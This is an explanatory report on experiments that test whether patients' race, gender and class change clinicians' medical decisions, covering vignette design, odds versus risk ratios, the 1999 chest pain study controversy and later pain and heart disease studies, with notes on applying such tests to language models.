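# Demographic cues in medical advice: what experiments on clinicians and language models show

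## Patient vignettes, demographic cues and the measures used to compare answers

A demographic cue is any information in a medical case that signals the patient's race, gender, class or other social identity. For decades researchers have placed such cues in vignettes, which are short written or filmed patient cases, and asked clinicians what they would do. This tests whether a patient's identity changes a decision when the clinical facts stay the same. Researchers now run the same kind of test on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because patients and doctors have begun to ask these models medical questions.

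*The effects of patient characteristics on ADHD diagnosis and treatment* reports a survey of primary care doctors about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each doctor read four vignettes about children, each three paragraphs long, and diagnosed and treated each child by choosing from a list. Only the first line of a vignette varied. It introduced a child of a certain age who was in the office for a visit, and described the child as "White" or "African-American" and as "privately insured" or "uninsured".

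If the insurance is held fixed, two versions of one of these cases differ only in the child's race. If a doctor who reads the first version diagnoses ADHD and a doctor who reads the second does not, this is weak evidence that race affected the diagnosis, since two doctors can easily disagree about the same child. But if a computer randomly assigns the versions to several hundred doctors and the diagnosis is clearly more common in one group, the word for the child's race is very probably the cause, because the only other explanation is chance.

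The survey strongly supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show which doctors were right about the child or why they differed. They may have reacted to race itself, or taken it as a hint about something missing from the text, such as the family's circumstances. They were also choosing from a list on a web page, not writing a prescription, so we need separate evidence to know whether doctors differ in the same way in the clinic.

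### Why experimenters use vignettes

Researchers can also study the medical records of real patients, which show large gaps in treatment between racial and ethnic groups. *Unequal Treatment* (2003), an Institute of Medicine report requested by the US Congress, gathers many examples. For instance, Black and Hispanic patients with broken bones were less likely than White patients to receive pain relief in emergency departments.

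Such a gap is harder to explain than to find. The committee listed several possible sources, even among patients with equal access to care. Patients may differ in their clinical needs or preferences. Healthcare systems, and the laws around them, may work differently for different groups. The last source is discrimination, which the committee defined broadly to include bias, stereotyping and uncertainty in clinical communication. It used "disparity" only for racial or ethnic differences in quality that access, need, preference and appropriateness of treatment do not explain.

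Researchers who work from records try to isolate the clinician's part by statistical adjustment, comparing patients who are alike in characteristics such as age and insurance. They can adjust only for what was recorded. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication*, an analysis of US primary care visits between 1999 and 2019, used a national survey that does not record how severe the pain was. Adjustment can also hide part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. The same analysis raises the possibility that insurance status signals class, which affects a doctor's empathy and then the prescription. If so, holding insurance constant removes that part of the effect. *Unequal Treatment* describes a similar problem with patient preferences, which depend partly on how the clinician explained the options, and concedes that separating access from quality of care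 is an "artificial exercise".

A vignette avoids these problems. The experimenter gives the patient the same illness in both versions and randomly assigns which cue each clinician sees. There is no real patient who might decline a treatment or fail to reach the hospital. These controls also limit what a vignette can explain. If Black patients receive worse care mainly because the hospitals near them are poorer, a vignette experiment may find no effect even though the gap in the records is real.

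Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021), in *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, reviewed 21 studies from 2007 to 2019 that used vignettes to explain unwarranted variation in care. Seventeen looked at ethnicity, nine at gender and seven at socioeconomic circumstances; none looked at disability or sexuality. They rated ten studies good, seven moderate and four low in quality. The low ratings came mainly from poor sampling and response rates. Only eight studies reported a response rate, and in three of those it was under 30%. Randomization keeps the comparison between versions fair among the clinicians who answered, but it doesn't make them representative of those who did not respond.

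### Stated and indirect cues

A demographic cue can be stated, as in "a Black woman", or indirect, where the reader has to infer the identity from a name, a dialect, a photograph or an account of money worries. Some experiments use both. *Development and testing of study tools and methods to examine ethnic bias*, a project with New Zealand medical students, described the patient as New Zealand European or Māori and also used an English or Māori surname.

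Every reader sees a stated cue, but the label may look odd on the page and lead the reader to guess what the study is about. An indirect cue is closer to ordinary life, where patients seldom announce their race, but some readers will miss it. A surname or an accent can also suggest class or birthplace along with ethnicity. If one man and one woman portray all the patients in photographs or films, Sheringham and colleagues point out, clinicians may be responding to those two people rather than to gender. Studies can address this by using several actors or pictures for each group, as nine of the 21 studies in their review did.

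Clinicians who know a study's purpose may also answer differently. The review describes an experiment on clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks that also tested doctors for implicit bias, an automatic association with a social group that is usually measured by reaction times on a sorting task. Bias scores were strongly related to treatment decisions for Black patients among doctors unaware of the study's aim, but the relationship was reversed among doctors who knew it. Experimenters therefore state a broader purpose or mix in unrelated cases as distractors.

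The way a test asks its question can also change the results, which is called an instrument effect. In a Dutch study of autism, paediatricians' spontaneous judgements differed by the child's ethnic background, but the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to rate the likelihood of autism directly. Sheringham and colleagues rated both of these studies only moderate, so the studies are better evidence that such problems can occur than of their usual size.

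### Who sees which version

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one case that differ only in the demographic cue. A factorial design varies several features at once and combines them. In the ADHD survey, each vignette had four possible first lines, one for each combination of two races and two insurance statuses, so the four vignettes could form 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 different sets. This design lets researchers estimate the effect of race separately from that of insurance and check whether the two interact, for example whether race matters only when the child is uninsured.

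In a between-subject design, each participant sees one version of the case and the researcher compares groups, while in a within-subject design, each participant sees more than one version and the researcher compares that person's answers. A within-subject design usually needs fewer people because it controls for some doctors diagnosing or prescribing more readily than others. It can also show whose decisions vary. One study of nurses' pain decisions in the review by Sheringham and colleagues found that only a minority of nurses let a patient's non-clinical features affect their decisions, but those nurses' decisions varied enough to shift the group average.

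The drawback is that the first version can influence the answer to the second, and a doctor who sees the same chest pain in two patients of different races will probably work out why. *Influence of psychiatric or social backgrounds on clinical decision making*, a trial with physicians in training at five teaching hospitals, used a compromise. The researchers wrote eight vignettes and divided the physicians into two groups. The first group saw extra background, such as a history of schizophrenia or free medical care with frequent visits, in four of the cases, and the second group saw it in the other four. Every physician answered cases with and without the extra information, but nobody saw the same case twice.

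Language models make the compromise unnecessary because a tester can submit both versions in separate sessions, and the model produces each answer with no information about the other. It can also answer thousands of counterfactual pairs without fatigue or order effects. The sessions must not share memory, however. ChatGPT can store memories from one health conversation and use them in later ones unless the user turns the feature off, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

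### The use of medical language models

According to the same announcement, more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. In the United States, 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, according to a June survey reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use is somewhat more common among Black (35%) and Hispanic (39%) adults than among White adults (29%), and more common among people with upper incomes (48%) than among those with lower incomes (28%).

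Clinicians have also adopted the tools quickly. Monthly users of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of their queries concerned clinical decisions, most often treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. In an American Medical Association survey, 81% of doctors used AI at work, but much of that use was for paperwork and summaries of research, and only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*).

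### Change, direction, accuracy and harm

The word "bias" can cover four different findings, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

A study may find only that answers change. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 counterfactual pairs, one version with a White patient and one with a Black patient, and asks each time whether the patient should go to the emergency department today. If the answers differ in 12 pairs, the flip rate is 12%. Some of those flips may have nothing to do with race, because a model can change its answer when the identical case is run again. The tester has to measure how often this happens (the instability floor) before attributing flips to the cue.

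A between-subject experiment cannot measure flips. If 90 of 100 doctors refer the White patient for a test and 80 of another 100 refer the Black patient, the net gap is 10 points. That gap could arise if 10 in every 100 doctors would refer only the White patient and none would refer only the Black patient, or if 20 would refer only the White patient and 10 only the Black patient. The share of doctors whose decision depends on race could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

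Flips can also differ in direction. If six of the model's 12 flips send only the White patient to hospital and six send only the Black patient, the model is unreliable but sends both groups to hospital equally often. If 11 of the 12 send only the White patient, it consistently leans toward sending White patients.

Even when the answers tilt consistently in one direction, a tester needs a reference answer, set by experts or guidelines as correct for the case, to tell who received the worse advice. If all the patients need emergency care, those 11 flips are under-triage of Black patients, meaning the model assigned their cases less urgency than they needed. If the complaints are trivial, the same flips mean that the model told White patients to go to hospital unnecessarily and gave Black patients the better advice. If guidelines allow either course, the tester can report a difference in treatment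 but not a loss of accuracy.

Demographic details are sometimes clinically relevant. A patient's sex, for example, can affect how likely a disease is. The two versions of a vignette may have different reference answers, so a changed answer is not necessarily an error.

A wrong answer harms someone only if a person acts on it and the mistake matters, and a nurse or a sceptical patient may catch it first. Vignette experiments involve no real patients, so they can at most identify errors that would be dangerous if someone acted on them. Researchers have to track real patients to show actual harm.

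### Odds ratios, risk ratios and risk differences

Researchers also have to choose how to express the size of a gap, and the same result can look trivial or alarming depending on that choice. The table uses invented numbers, with 100 clinicians answering each version of a case. "Risk" here means how often a decision occurs, whether or not it is bad.

| Decision | White patient | Black patient | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
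|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer for a test | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | −10 points | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Do not refer | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | +10 points | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Admit to hospital | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 | −1 point | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The risk difference is the percentage-point gap between the groups, here 80% minus 90%, or −10 points. The risk ratio divides one percentage by the other. Here it is 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89, so clinicians refer the Black patient 89% as often as the White patient. The odds ratio divides the odds for one group by the odds for the other, where the odds are the number of clinicians who refer the patient divided by the number who do not. The odds of referral are 80 to 20, or 4, for the Black patient and 90 to 10, or 9, for the White patient, so the odds ratio is 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44.

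A reader who mistakes the odds ratio of 0.44 for a risk ratio (a ratio of probabilities) will greatly overestimate the gap, believing that the Black patient is less than half as likely to get the test. The error grows as a decision becomes more common. In the last row, where clinicians rarely admit patients, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal.

Researchers keep using odds ratios partly because they come from logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions with several factors at once. They are also convenient because counting the clinicians who do not refer, instead of those who do, only inverts the ratio, from 0.44 to 2.25. With risk ratios, the choice of what to count changes the apparent size of the gap. From the same answers, one writer could correctly report that the Black patient is 11% less likely to get the test, and another that the Black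 patient is twice as likely to go without it. The risk difference is 10 points either way and converts directly into a number of patients, but it makes the halving of admissions in the last row look negligible. The safest practice, as the dispute over a 1999 experiment on chest pain showed, is to print the two underlying percentages beside whichever measure the researcher prefers.

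## The 1999 chest pain experiment and the dispute over its numbers

Schulman, Berlin and colleagues published *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 1999. They tested whether race and sex affected which patients primary care physicians would refer for cardiac catheterization when the chest pain was the same. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it. Studies of hospital records had already found that Black patients, and in some studies women, underwent the procedure less often, but nobody had directly tested how far physicians' recommendations were responsible.

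### The filmed patients and the decision

The researchers created 144 versions of the case by varying the patient's race (Black or White), sex, age (55 or 70), coronary risk (low or high), type of chest pain (three kinds) and exercise stress test result (three kinds). Eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age, read the scripts on film. They wore identical gowns and made the same hand movements, and the camera stayed in the same position. An opening screen listed the same occupation and insurance for all patients of the same age.

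The 720 physicians were attending one of two national conferences, in 1996 and 1997, and volunteered to spend ten minutes at a computer in the exhibit hall. The researchers told them the study was about clinical decision making and did not mention race or sex. In this between-subject design, each physician saw one randomly assigned case, with 180 physicians for each combination of patient race and sex.

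After watching the interview, the physician estimated the probability that the patient had significant coronary disease and decided whether to order a stress test. The program then displayed a stress test result, which was abnormal in every version, and the physician gave a new estimate and made a decision about catheterization.

The physicians' probability estimates help to rule out one reasonable explanation for referring fewer women, that physicians thought they were less likely to have heart disease. Before the stress test, physicians did give women a lower probability than men (64.1% against 69.2%). After it, the estimates were nearly equal for women and men (86.1% and 87.5%) and for Black and White patients (86.2% and 87.4%), but referrals still differed.

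Schulman and colleagues reported the difference as odds ratios, adjusted for the physicians' estimates and the other factors in the case. The odds ratio for women compared with men was 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.4 to 0.9. The odds ratio and interval were the same for Black patients compared with White patients. In a further analysis, they compared Black women with White men and found an odds ratio of 0.4, with an interval of 0.2 to 0.7.

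The physicians ordered stress tests for 97.8% of Black patients and 93.3% of White patients, so they did not order every test less often for Black patients.

### Why "60% as likely" was wrong

Many reporters read the odds ratio of 0.6 as a ratio of probabilities. *USA Today* reported that physicians were 40% less likely to refer Black people and women, according to *MINORITY HEALTH*, California Healthline's February 1999 news digest. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* instead printed the percentages, 91% against 85%, and added that Black women accounted for most of the difference. The trade press made the same mistake as *USA Today* with the odds ratio of 0.4. *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999) told clinicians that Black women received "just 40% of the referrals" of White men.

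The published percentages are enough to check these statements. Physicians referred 90.6% of White patients, which is 326 of 360, and 84.7% of Black patients, which is 305 of 360. The calculation runs as follows:

- The odds of referral were 326 ÷ 34 = 9.59 for White patients and 305 ÷ 55 = 5.55 for Black patients.
- The odds ratio is 5.55 ÷ 9.59 = 0.58, which rounds to the published 0.6.
- The risk ratio is 84.7 ÷ 90.6 = 0.93.
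- The risk difference is about 6 percentage points.

Physicians were about 7% less likely to refer Black patients than white patients. If they had been 60% as likely to refer Black patients, they would have referred 0.6 × 90.6% = 54% of them, not 85%. Penn LDI's *1999 NEJM Article on Physician Racial, Gender Bias Stirs Controversy*, a later account from the research institute behind the study, uses the 7% figure.

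Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch, physicians at Dartmouth Medical School, made this argument in the same journal in July 1999. *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999), the school's press release about their article, lists three complaints: the odds ratio made the gap look much larger than it was, the paper compared the wrong groups, and the researchers assumed without justification that catheterization was the best care. The critics mostly blamed the researchers and the journal, writing that "the media simply reported what they were told".

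### One group behind two apparent effects

The complaint about the wrong groups is more serious because it changes who the finding is about. Schulman and colleagues published a referral rate for each race and each sex but not for the four groups that combine them. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch reported that White men, Black men and White women all had the same rate. Physicians referred 326 White patients, so an equal rate means 163 White men and 163 White women. The same rate gives 163 Black men, so the remaining 142 of the 305 Black patients referred were women.

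| Patients referred | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 163 of 180 (90.6%) | 163 of 180 (90.6%) | 326 of 360 (90.6%) |
| Black | 163 of 180 (90.6%) | 142 of 180 (78.9%) | 305 of 360 (84.7%) |
| Both races | 326 of 360 (90.6%) | 305 of 360 (84.7%) | 631 of 720 (87.6%) |

The Dartmouth release gives a referral rate of 78% for Black women, slightly below the 78.9% that these totals imply. With 142 referrals, the odds of referral are 142 ÷ 38 = 3.74 for Black women, against 163 ÷ 17 = 9.59 for White men. The odds ratio is 0.39, which rounds to the published 0.4. The risk ratio is 78.9 ÷ 90.6 = 0.87, and the risk difference is 11.7 percentage points.

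In a letter to the journal, Gerard Helft, Stephen Worthley and Sylvie Chokron of Mount Sinai Medical Center used counts instead of ratios. They wrote that out of ten patients in each group, physicians would refer nine White men, nine Black men, nine White women and eight Black women. These counts are easy to understand, though the rounding makes the gap slightly smaller.

The table shows how one group's result came to look like two general effects. The low rate for Black women pulls down both the average for Black patients and the average for women, which is why the figures for race and sex are identical. A reader who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that physicians in this experiment referred Black men and White women less often than White men.

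Schulman and colleagues tested for an interaction between race and sex, and wrote that their findings were most striking for Black women. The test gave a P value of 0.06, meaning that a pattern at least this uneven would arise about 6% of the time if race and sex acted independently on the odds. That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, but it is a poor reason to put the averages first, because detecting an interaction takes many more participants than detecting an average effect.

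The same uncertainty should make the critics cautious about Black men and White women. Suppose that being Black and being a woman each reduced the odds of referral by the same factor. The totals in the table would then imply referral rates of about 93% for White men, 88% for Black men and for White women, and 81% for Black women. Each of these is within three points of the observed rate, a difference that chance could easily produce with only 180 physicians in a group. The published odds ratio for Black men compared with White men was 1.0, but its confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 2.1, so the experiment was too small to rule out an effect for Black men.

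This weakens one of the harsher criticisms of the study. *Theory vs. Evidence* (Justman, 2025), an essay attacking research on unconscious bias in medicine, calls a bias against Black women but not Black men "ludicrous". Such a bias may be surprising, but stereotypes can attach to a combination of race and sex, and Schulman and colleagues cited hospital data in which non-White women had the lowest rates of heart procedures. The study could also have missed a smaller effect on Black men.

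### Whether catheterization was the right answer

Physicians were more than twice as likely to leave a Black woman without a referral (38 of 180, or 21.1%) as a White man (17 of 180, or 9.4%). The gap looks modest in the risk ratio of 0.87 because that ratio compares the shares of patients who were referred. Which comparison matters more depends on whether these patients needed the procedure.

Schulman told reporters in February that all of the patients should have been referred for catheterization. His critics replied that the procedure is invasive and that more care is not always better. The published experiment cannot settle the dispute. Four cardiologists classified the type of pain in each script, but the paper reports no expert judgment on which of the 144 cases warranted the procedure.

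The physicians' own referrals cannot serve as a reference answer either. They referred 88.9% of the low-risk patients and 86.4% of the high-risk patients, who had smoked a pack of cigarettes a day for 30 years and had higher blood pressure. When the screen showed an abnormal stress test, most physicians referred almost everyone. The experiment therefore measured a difference in treatment, which is a loss of accuracy only if Schulman was right about what the patients needed.

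### Two actors for each group

Even the result for Black women is weakly supported, because it comes from only two actors, one aged 55 and one aged 70, each seen by 90 physicians. If one of them described her pain less convincingly than the other actors did, physicians might have referred her less often for that reason, and the difference would have appeared in the analysis as an effect of race and sex.

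In a clarification that Justman quotes, the journal's editors wrote that the result came mainly from physicians' reactions to the older Black actress, with the younger one contributing less. Justman attributes this to "bad acting", a stronger claim than the quoted clarification supports. Physicians may have been reluctant to send older Black women in particular for an invasive procedure. Because the experiment used only one actor for each combination of race, sex and age, nobody can separate that reluctance from a reaction to one woman's performance.

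Schulman and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. Besides standardizing the gowns and gestures, they asked the physicians to rate each patient on ten personal characteristics and to predict, for example, whether the patient would miss appointments. Seven of the ten ratings differed between the groups. For example, Black women scored highest for friendliness and happiness, and physicians rated Black patients as having lower socioeconomic status than White patients even though their jobs and insurance were identical. Adding these ratings to the analysis did not change the main results.

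That is somewhat reassuring, but ten rating scales can miss something that mattered in a performance. The researchers also argued that randomization kept their statistical tests valid even if the ratings were imperfect. This is true for comparisons between these eight actors but not for conclusions about Black women in general, because randomly assigning physicians to films could not balance the actors' individual manners across the races.

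Calculated from the counts in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black women and White men runs from 4 to 19 percentage points. That range accounts for chance in which physicians saw which film, but not for the choice of actors. With another thousand physicians, the study would only have measured the reaction to the same two women more precisely. Tests of language models have the same problem when they use only a few names to represent a race.

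### The authors' reply and the journal's response

In July, California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* reported that the study had already prompted meetings at the White House and talk of congressional hearings. The researchers conceded in their published reply that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion. They did not withdraw their interpretation, and they hoped the study would encourage the profession to seek ways to eliminate unconscious bias. Two of the journal's editors, Gregory Curfman and Jerome Kassirer, accepted responsibility for the media's overinterpretation. They wrote that racism and sexism are prevalent in American life but that "the evidence of racism and sexism in this study was overstated".

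The clarification received far less coverage than the original study, a complaint made at the time in PR News' *Media needs better clarification of controversial medical research*.

The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists objected that the lower rate for Black women mattered however anyone reported it. The critics had not disputed that rate. Physicians referred 79% of the Black women and 91% of everyone else, a gap unlikely to be due to chance in how physicians were assigned. The gap was far smaller than the headlines suggested, and it may be partly due to the two particular actresses who played these patients.

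The evidence for unconscious bias as the cause is much weaker. In an interview for *Does bias affect physician decision making?*, Schulman suggested that physicians in brief encounters have no time to override automatic stereotypes. The experiment did not measure implicit bias, and the researchers acknowledged in their paper that they could not tell what form any bias took.

The setting also limits the result. Schulman and colleagues pointed out that the volunteers may have been better informed than other physicians or more interested in heart disease. The volunteers watched a recording, so they could not question the patient. Robert Like, a family physician interviewed for the same article, noted that the filmed patients were passive, whereas real patients ask questions and take part in the decision.

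The experiment nevertheless had a lasting influence. Congress funded the *Unequal Treatment* report soon afterwards. *Unequal Treatment* discussed the experiment at greater length than any other trial of bias in clinical decisions and called for research to replicate it. Later vignette experiments on heart disease tried to do so.

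## Later vignette experiments with clinicians on race, gender and class

Many of the later experiments on race concerned pain rather than heart disease. No laboratory test measures pain, so clinicians have to judge how much a patient feels. US hospital records had already shown that Black patients received less pain medication.

### False beliefs about biology and ratings of pain

Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, asked whether mistaken ideas about biology help explain this gap. They recruited 418 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Each trainee read two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and the other with a White patient. Each case stated the patient's race and gave a name such as Darnell or Connor. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10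 and wrote down what medication they would recommend.

This experiment had a reference answer, unlike the 1999 chest pain experiment. The researchers showed the cases to ten experienced physicians. Nine recommended an opioid for the fracture and eight for the kidney stone, so the researchers counted an opioid as the only accurate answer in both cases.

After the cases, the trainees rated 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, from 1 (definitely untrue) to 6 (definitely true). Eleven were false, such as the statement that Black people have thicker skin. The main analysis covered the 222 trainees who were White, born in the United States and native English speakers. Half of them rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true, but on average they accepted 12% of the false statements.

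White trainees as a whole showed no significant racial bias in pain ratings or treatment. A difference appeared only when the researchers compared trainees whose belief scores were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above and below the mean. The middle row of the table is the midpoint of the other two rows.

| False beliefs among White trainees | Pain rating of the Black patient, compared with the White patient | Accurate treatment for the Black patient, compared with the White patient |
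|---|---|---|
| Above average | 0.45 points lower | 15 percentage points less often |
| Average | About the same | 4 to 5 percentage points less often |
| Below average | 0.48 points higher | 6 percentage points more often |

Both gaps in pain ratings were statistically significant, but for treatment only the 15-point gap was. So the trainees who made worse recommendations for the Black patient were the White trainees with more false beliefs. Even they mostly doubted the statements. The average belief score was 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.73, so the top row, one standard deviation above the average, represents a score of 2.7, between "probably untrue" and "possibly untrue".

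The researchers varied only the patient's race, not what the trainees believed, so the experiment cannot show that false beliefs caused the bias. The ratings also fit that explanation poorly, because trainees with more false beliefs rated the White patient's pain higher than other trainees did, but did not rate the Black patient's pain lower.

The results for non-White trainees raise a further doubt. *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the same team, analysed 111 non-White trainees from the original sample. They held the false beliefs about as strongly as the White trainees, and 42% accepted the statement about thicker skin, compared with 34% of White trainees. But their beliefs did not predict a racial difference in their pain ratings or treatment. Trawalter and colleagues suggest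 that non-White trainees either ignore these beliefs when they judge a patient or correct for them. Alternatively, the beliefs may be correlated among White trainees with some other attitude that the study did not measure.

The treatment result also depends on the statistical model. The main analysis gave a P value of 0.018, but two standard models for yes-or-no outcomes gave 0.061 and 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

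Hoffman and colleagues ran a companion experiment with 92 White members of the public, recruited online through Mechanical Turk. Participants who held more false beliefs rated a Black person's pain lower than a White person's. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 Mechanical Turk experiments from the same journal, with samples 3.5 times as large on average. Fourteen replicated, and the effects averaged 45% of their original size. FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the companion experiment among the failures. The replication did not involve medical trainees, so it neither confirms nor refutes the result for trainees, but that result has lost some of its support.

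### Null and reversed results for race

The largest of these experiments found almost no effect of race. Tamayo-Sarver, Dawson and colleagues (2003), in *The effect of race/ethnicity and desirable social characteristics on physicians' decisions*, mailed three vignettes to practising emergency physicians in the United States, and 2,872 (53%) replied. The physicians decided whether to prescribe an opioid at discharge. In each vignette, the prescribing rates for African American, Hispanic and White patients differed by less than two percentage points.

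With a sample of this size, if about a third of the physicians saw each version of a case, the margin of error for a gap between two groups is at most about five points. The study would therefore very likely have detected a gap of 12 points, like the one between Black women and White men in the chest pain experiment, but it could have missed a gap of a few points.

FitzGerald and Hurst (2017) object in their systematic review, *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, that each physician saw three patients of three different ethnicities and so probably guessed the study's purpose. That could have hidden a bias. But the result is consistent with the experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, where White trainees, on average, also treated the two patients much alike.

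*Unconscious race and social class bias among acute care surgical clinicians*, by Haider, Schneider and colleagues, tested 215 clinicians at a major trauma centre, who answered three questions on each of eight vignettes (HealthDay, 2015). Most showed implicit bias, with a moderate average preference by race and a strong one by social class, but the researchers found no link between these biases and how clinicians managed the cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinical decisions unaffected by unconscious racial, social class biases, survey finds*. An earlier study by Haider's group found no link between medical students' implicit racial bias and their assessment of pain. Both findings concern bias scores, and clinicians could still treat Black and White patients differently for reasons that such scores do not capture. The studies are therefore weaker evidence about demographic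 cues than the headlines make them appear.

Other experiments found effects opposite to those researchers expected. In one that Sheringham and colleagues rated good, nurses generally rated the pain of African American patients higher and were more ready to give them opioids. FitzGerald and Hurst describe a survey of 382 US physicians in which race alone had no significant effect on whether they would increase a patient's opioid treatment. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the physicians were more likely to increase it for Black patients who behaved in a "challenging" way, for instance by demanding a specific opioid, than for Black patients who did not.

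### Gender and the filmed heart disease patients

The later experiments most like the 1999 one were by McKinlay, Arber and colleagues, who showed doctors filmed consultations about coronary heart disease. The films varied the patient's age, gender, race and class. The participants were 256 primary care doctors in the United States and Britain, and later analyses added 128 doctors in Germany. The doctors watched during a normal working day, and about 60% to 65% of those approached took part, which is a much better basis for generalizing than using volunteers at a conference.

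According to FitzGerald and Hurst, gender affected several stages of the consultation. Doctors in both countries would have asked men more questions. They would have asked middle-aged women the fewest questions and prescribed them the least medication appropriate for heart disease. In an analysis of 128 US doctors, the doctors were less likely to choose four of five types of physical examination for women than for men. They were also less certain that middle-aged women had heart disease, and twice as likely to give them a mental health diagnosis as they were to give one to men of the same age.

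Race had a less consistent effect in the same films. One analysis found that it influenced decisions in both countries, and another found that US doctors were less certain of heart disease in Black patients. A third found no effect of race on whether US doctors followed guidelines. The review reports the direction of these differences but usually not their size, so it is hard to say how many patients they would affect.

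Doctors' lower certainty about middle-aged women does not seem to come simply from a belief that heart disease is rarer among them, which would be a reasonable basis for it. A related experiment with 256 US doctors tested this by also asking how common the disease was in different groups. For 48% of the doctors, these estimates were inconsistent with their judgement of the individual patient, and taking the estimates into account did not reduce the gender difference in certainty.

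Heart disease experiments have produced mixed results on gender. A mailed survey of 544 US physicians, 70% of whom replied, found that neither the patient's gender nor race significantly affected the physicians' treatment preferences. In an Israeli experiment, 172 physicians judged women's risk lower than men's and prescribed women fewer cholesterol-lowering drugs and less aspirin.

Treatment choices can also vary with the clinician's own gender. In a 2014 experiment by Hirsh and colleagues, 98 clinicians judged simulated patients with back pain. *Physician gender as a source of implicit bias affecting clinical decision-making processes* (Champagne-Langabeer and Hedges, 2021) reports that female clinicians were more likely than male ones to choose psychosocial therapies and medication, even after Hirsh and colleagues controlled for scores on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes. This difference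 between clinicians would exist even if each of them treated male and female patients identically.

Some researchers have looked for differences in how male and female clinicians respond to the same cue. One US experiment asked 99 physicians to treat back pain, some of them while also doing a distracting task. Male physicians were more likely to prescribe opioids to White patients under the heavier mental load, but to Black patients under the lighter load. Female physicians were more likely to prescribe them to Black patients under both loads, especially the heavier one. Sheringham and colleagues rated this study good and took it as support for the idea that pressure changes bias. The pattern would be very important in practice if it held up, but dividing the physicians by patient race, mental load and physician gender leaves eight groups with an average of only 12 physicians in each.

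### Class, and race as a cue to class

Experiments on class vary a patient's occupation, income or insurance, and their results are as mixed as those for race. In the emergency medicine experiment, Tamayo-Sarver and colleagues also randomly included or left out socially desirable details, such as a high-prestige occupation. Including them raised opioid prescribing by 4 percentage points for migraine (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 8) and by 6 points for back pain (3 to 8). These effects are small but larger than the differences by race in the same experiment. They may not be due to class alone, because the added details included a regular primary care doctor, who could check on the patient afterwards.

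The same difficulty affects the survey of 544 physicians on heart disease. Their treatment preferences varied with the patient's "social circumstances", meaning a wish for an active lifestyle or the demands of a career or family. A doctor might treat such patients differently because of their treatment needs rather than their status.

In the filmed heart disease consultations, class had no effect on doctors' decisions in the main US and British comparison. A Saudi experiment found that class made no difference to the accuracy or speed of diagnosis, but it included only 45 physicians and could have missed a substantial effect. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* (Meidert, Dönnges and colleagues, 2023) includes the Saudi study.

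Clinicians can infer a patient's class from their race. FitzGerald and Hurst describe two filmed experiments on depression, one with 321 psychiatrists and one with 178 primary care physicians. Neither found that race or gender affected the diagnosis of major depression, but in both, doctors rated White patients as having higher socioeconomic status than Black patients. The psychiatrists also tended to see patients they rated lower in status as more hostile. The physicians in the 1999 experiment had made the same inference about status.

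This inference might explain some effects that researchers attribute to race. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) reports four experiments in which Americans, including nurses and nursing students, assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people. In two further experiments, the researchers traced this assumption to perceptions of status and hardship rather than to race itself.

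Knowing which assumption led doctors to give a Black patient less pain relief matters for interpreting an experiment and for deciding how to correct the problem, though it makes little difference to the patient. Accurate information about the patient's circumstances might remove the gap if doctors withhold treatment because they assume that the patient is poor and cannot return for follow-up, but it would not if they react to race whatever the patient's circumstances.

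Researchers can separate the effects of race and class to some extent by varying both. An experiment with 524 US clinicians did this for intrauterine contraception, a device that a clinician places in the womb. Clinicians were more likely to recommend it to Black and Latina women of low status than to White women of low status, but race had no effect among women of high status. In the filmed heart disease consultations, by contrast, race affected some decisions while class did not. Assumptions about class may therefore explain some effects of race, but probably not all of them. Stating a patient's occupation does not rule out such assumptions, since doctors may still infer other things about the patient's background.

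In a US experiment on diabetes, primary care doctors' diagnoses of a filmed patient varied with race and ethnicity rather than class, whereas undiagnosed signs of diabetes in the community varied with class rather than race. If both results are right, the doctors were paying attention to the less informative characteristic. However, Sheringham and colleagues rated the experiment only moderate in quality.

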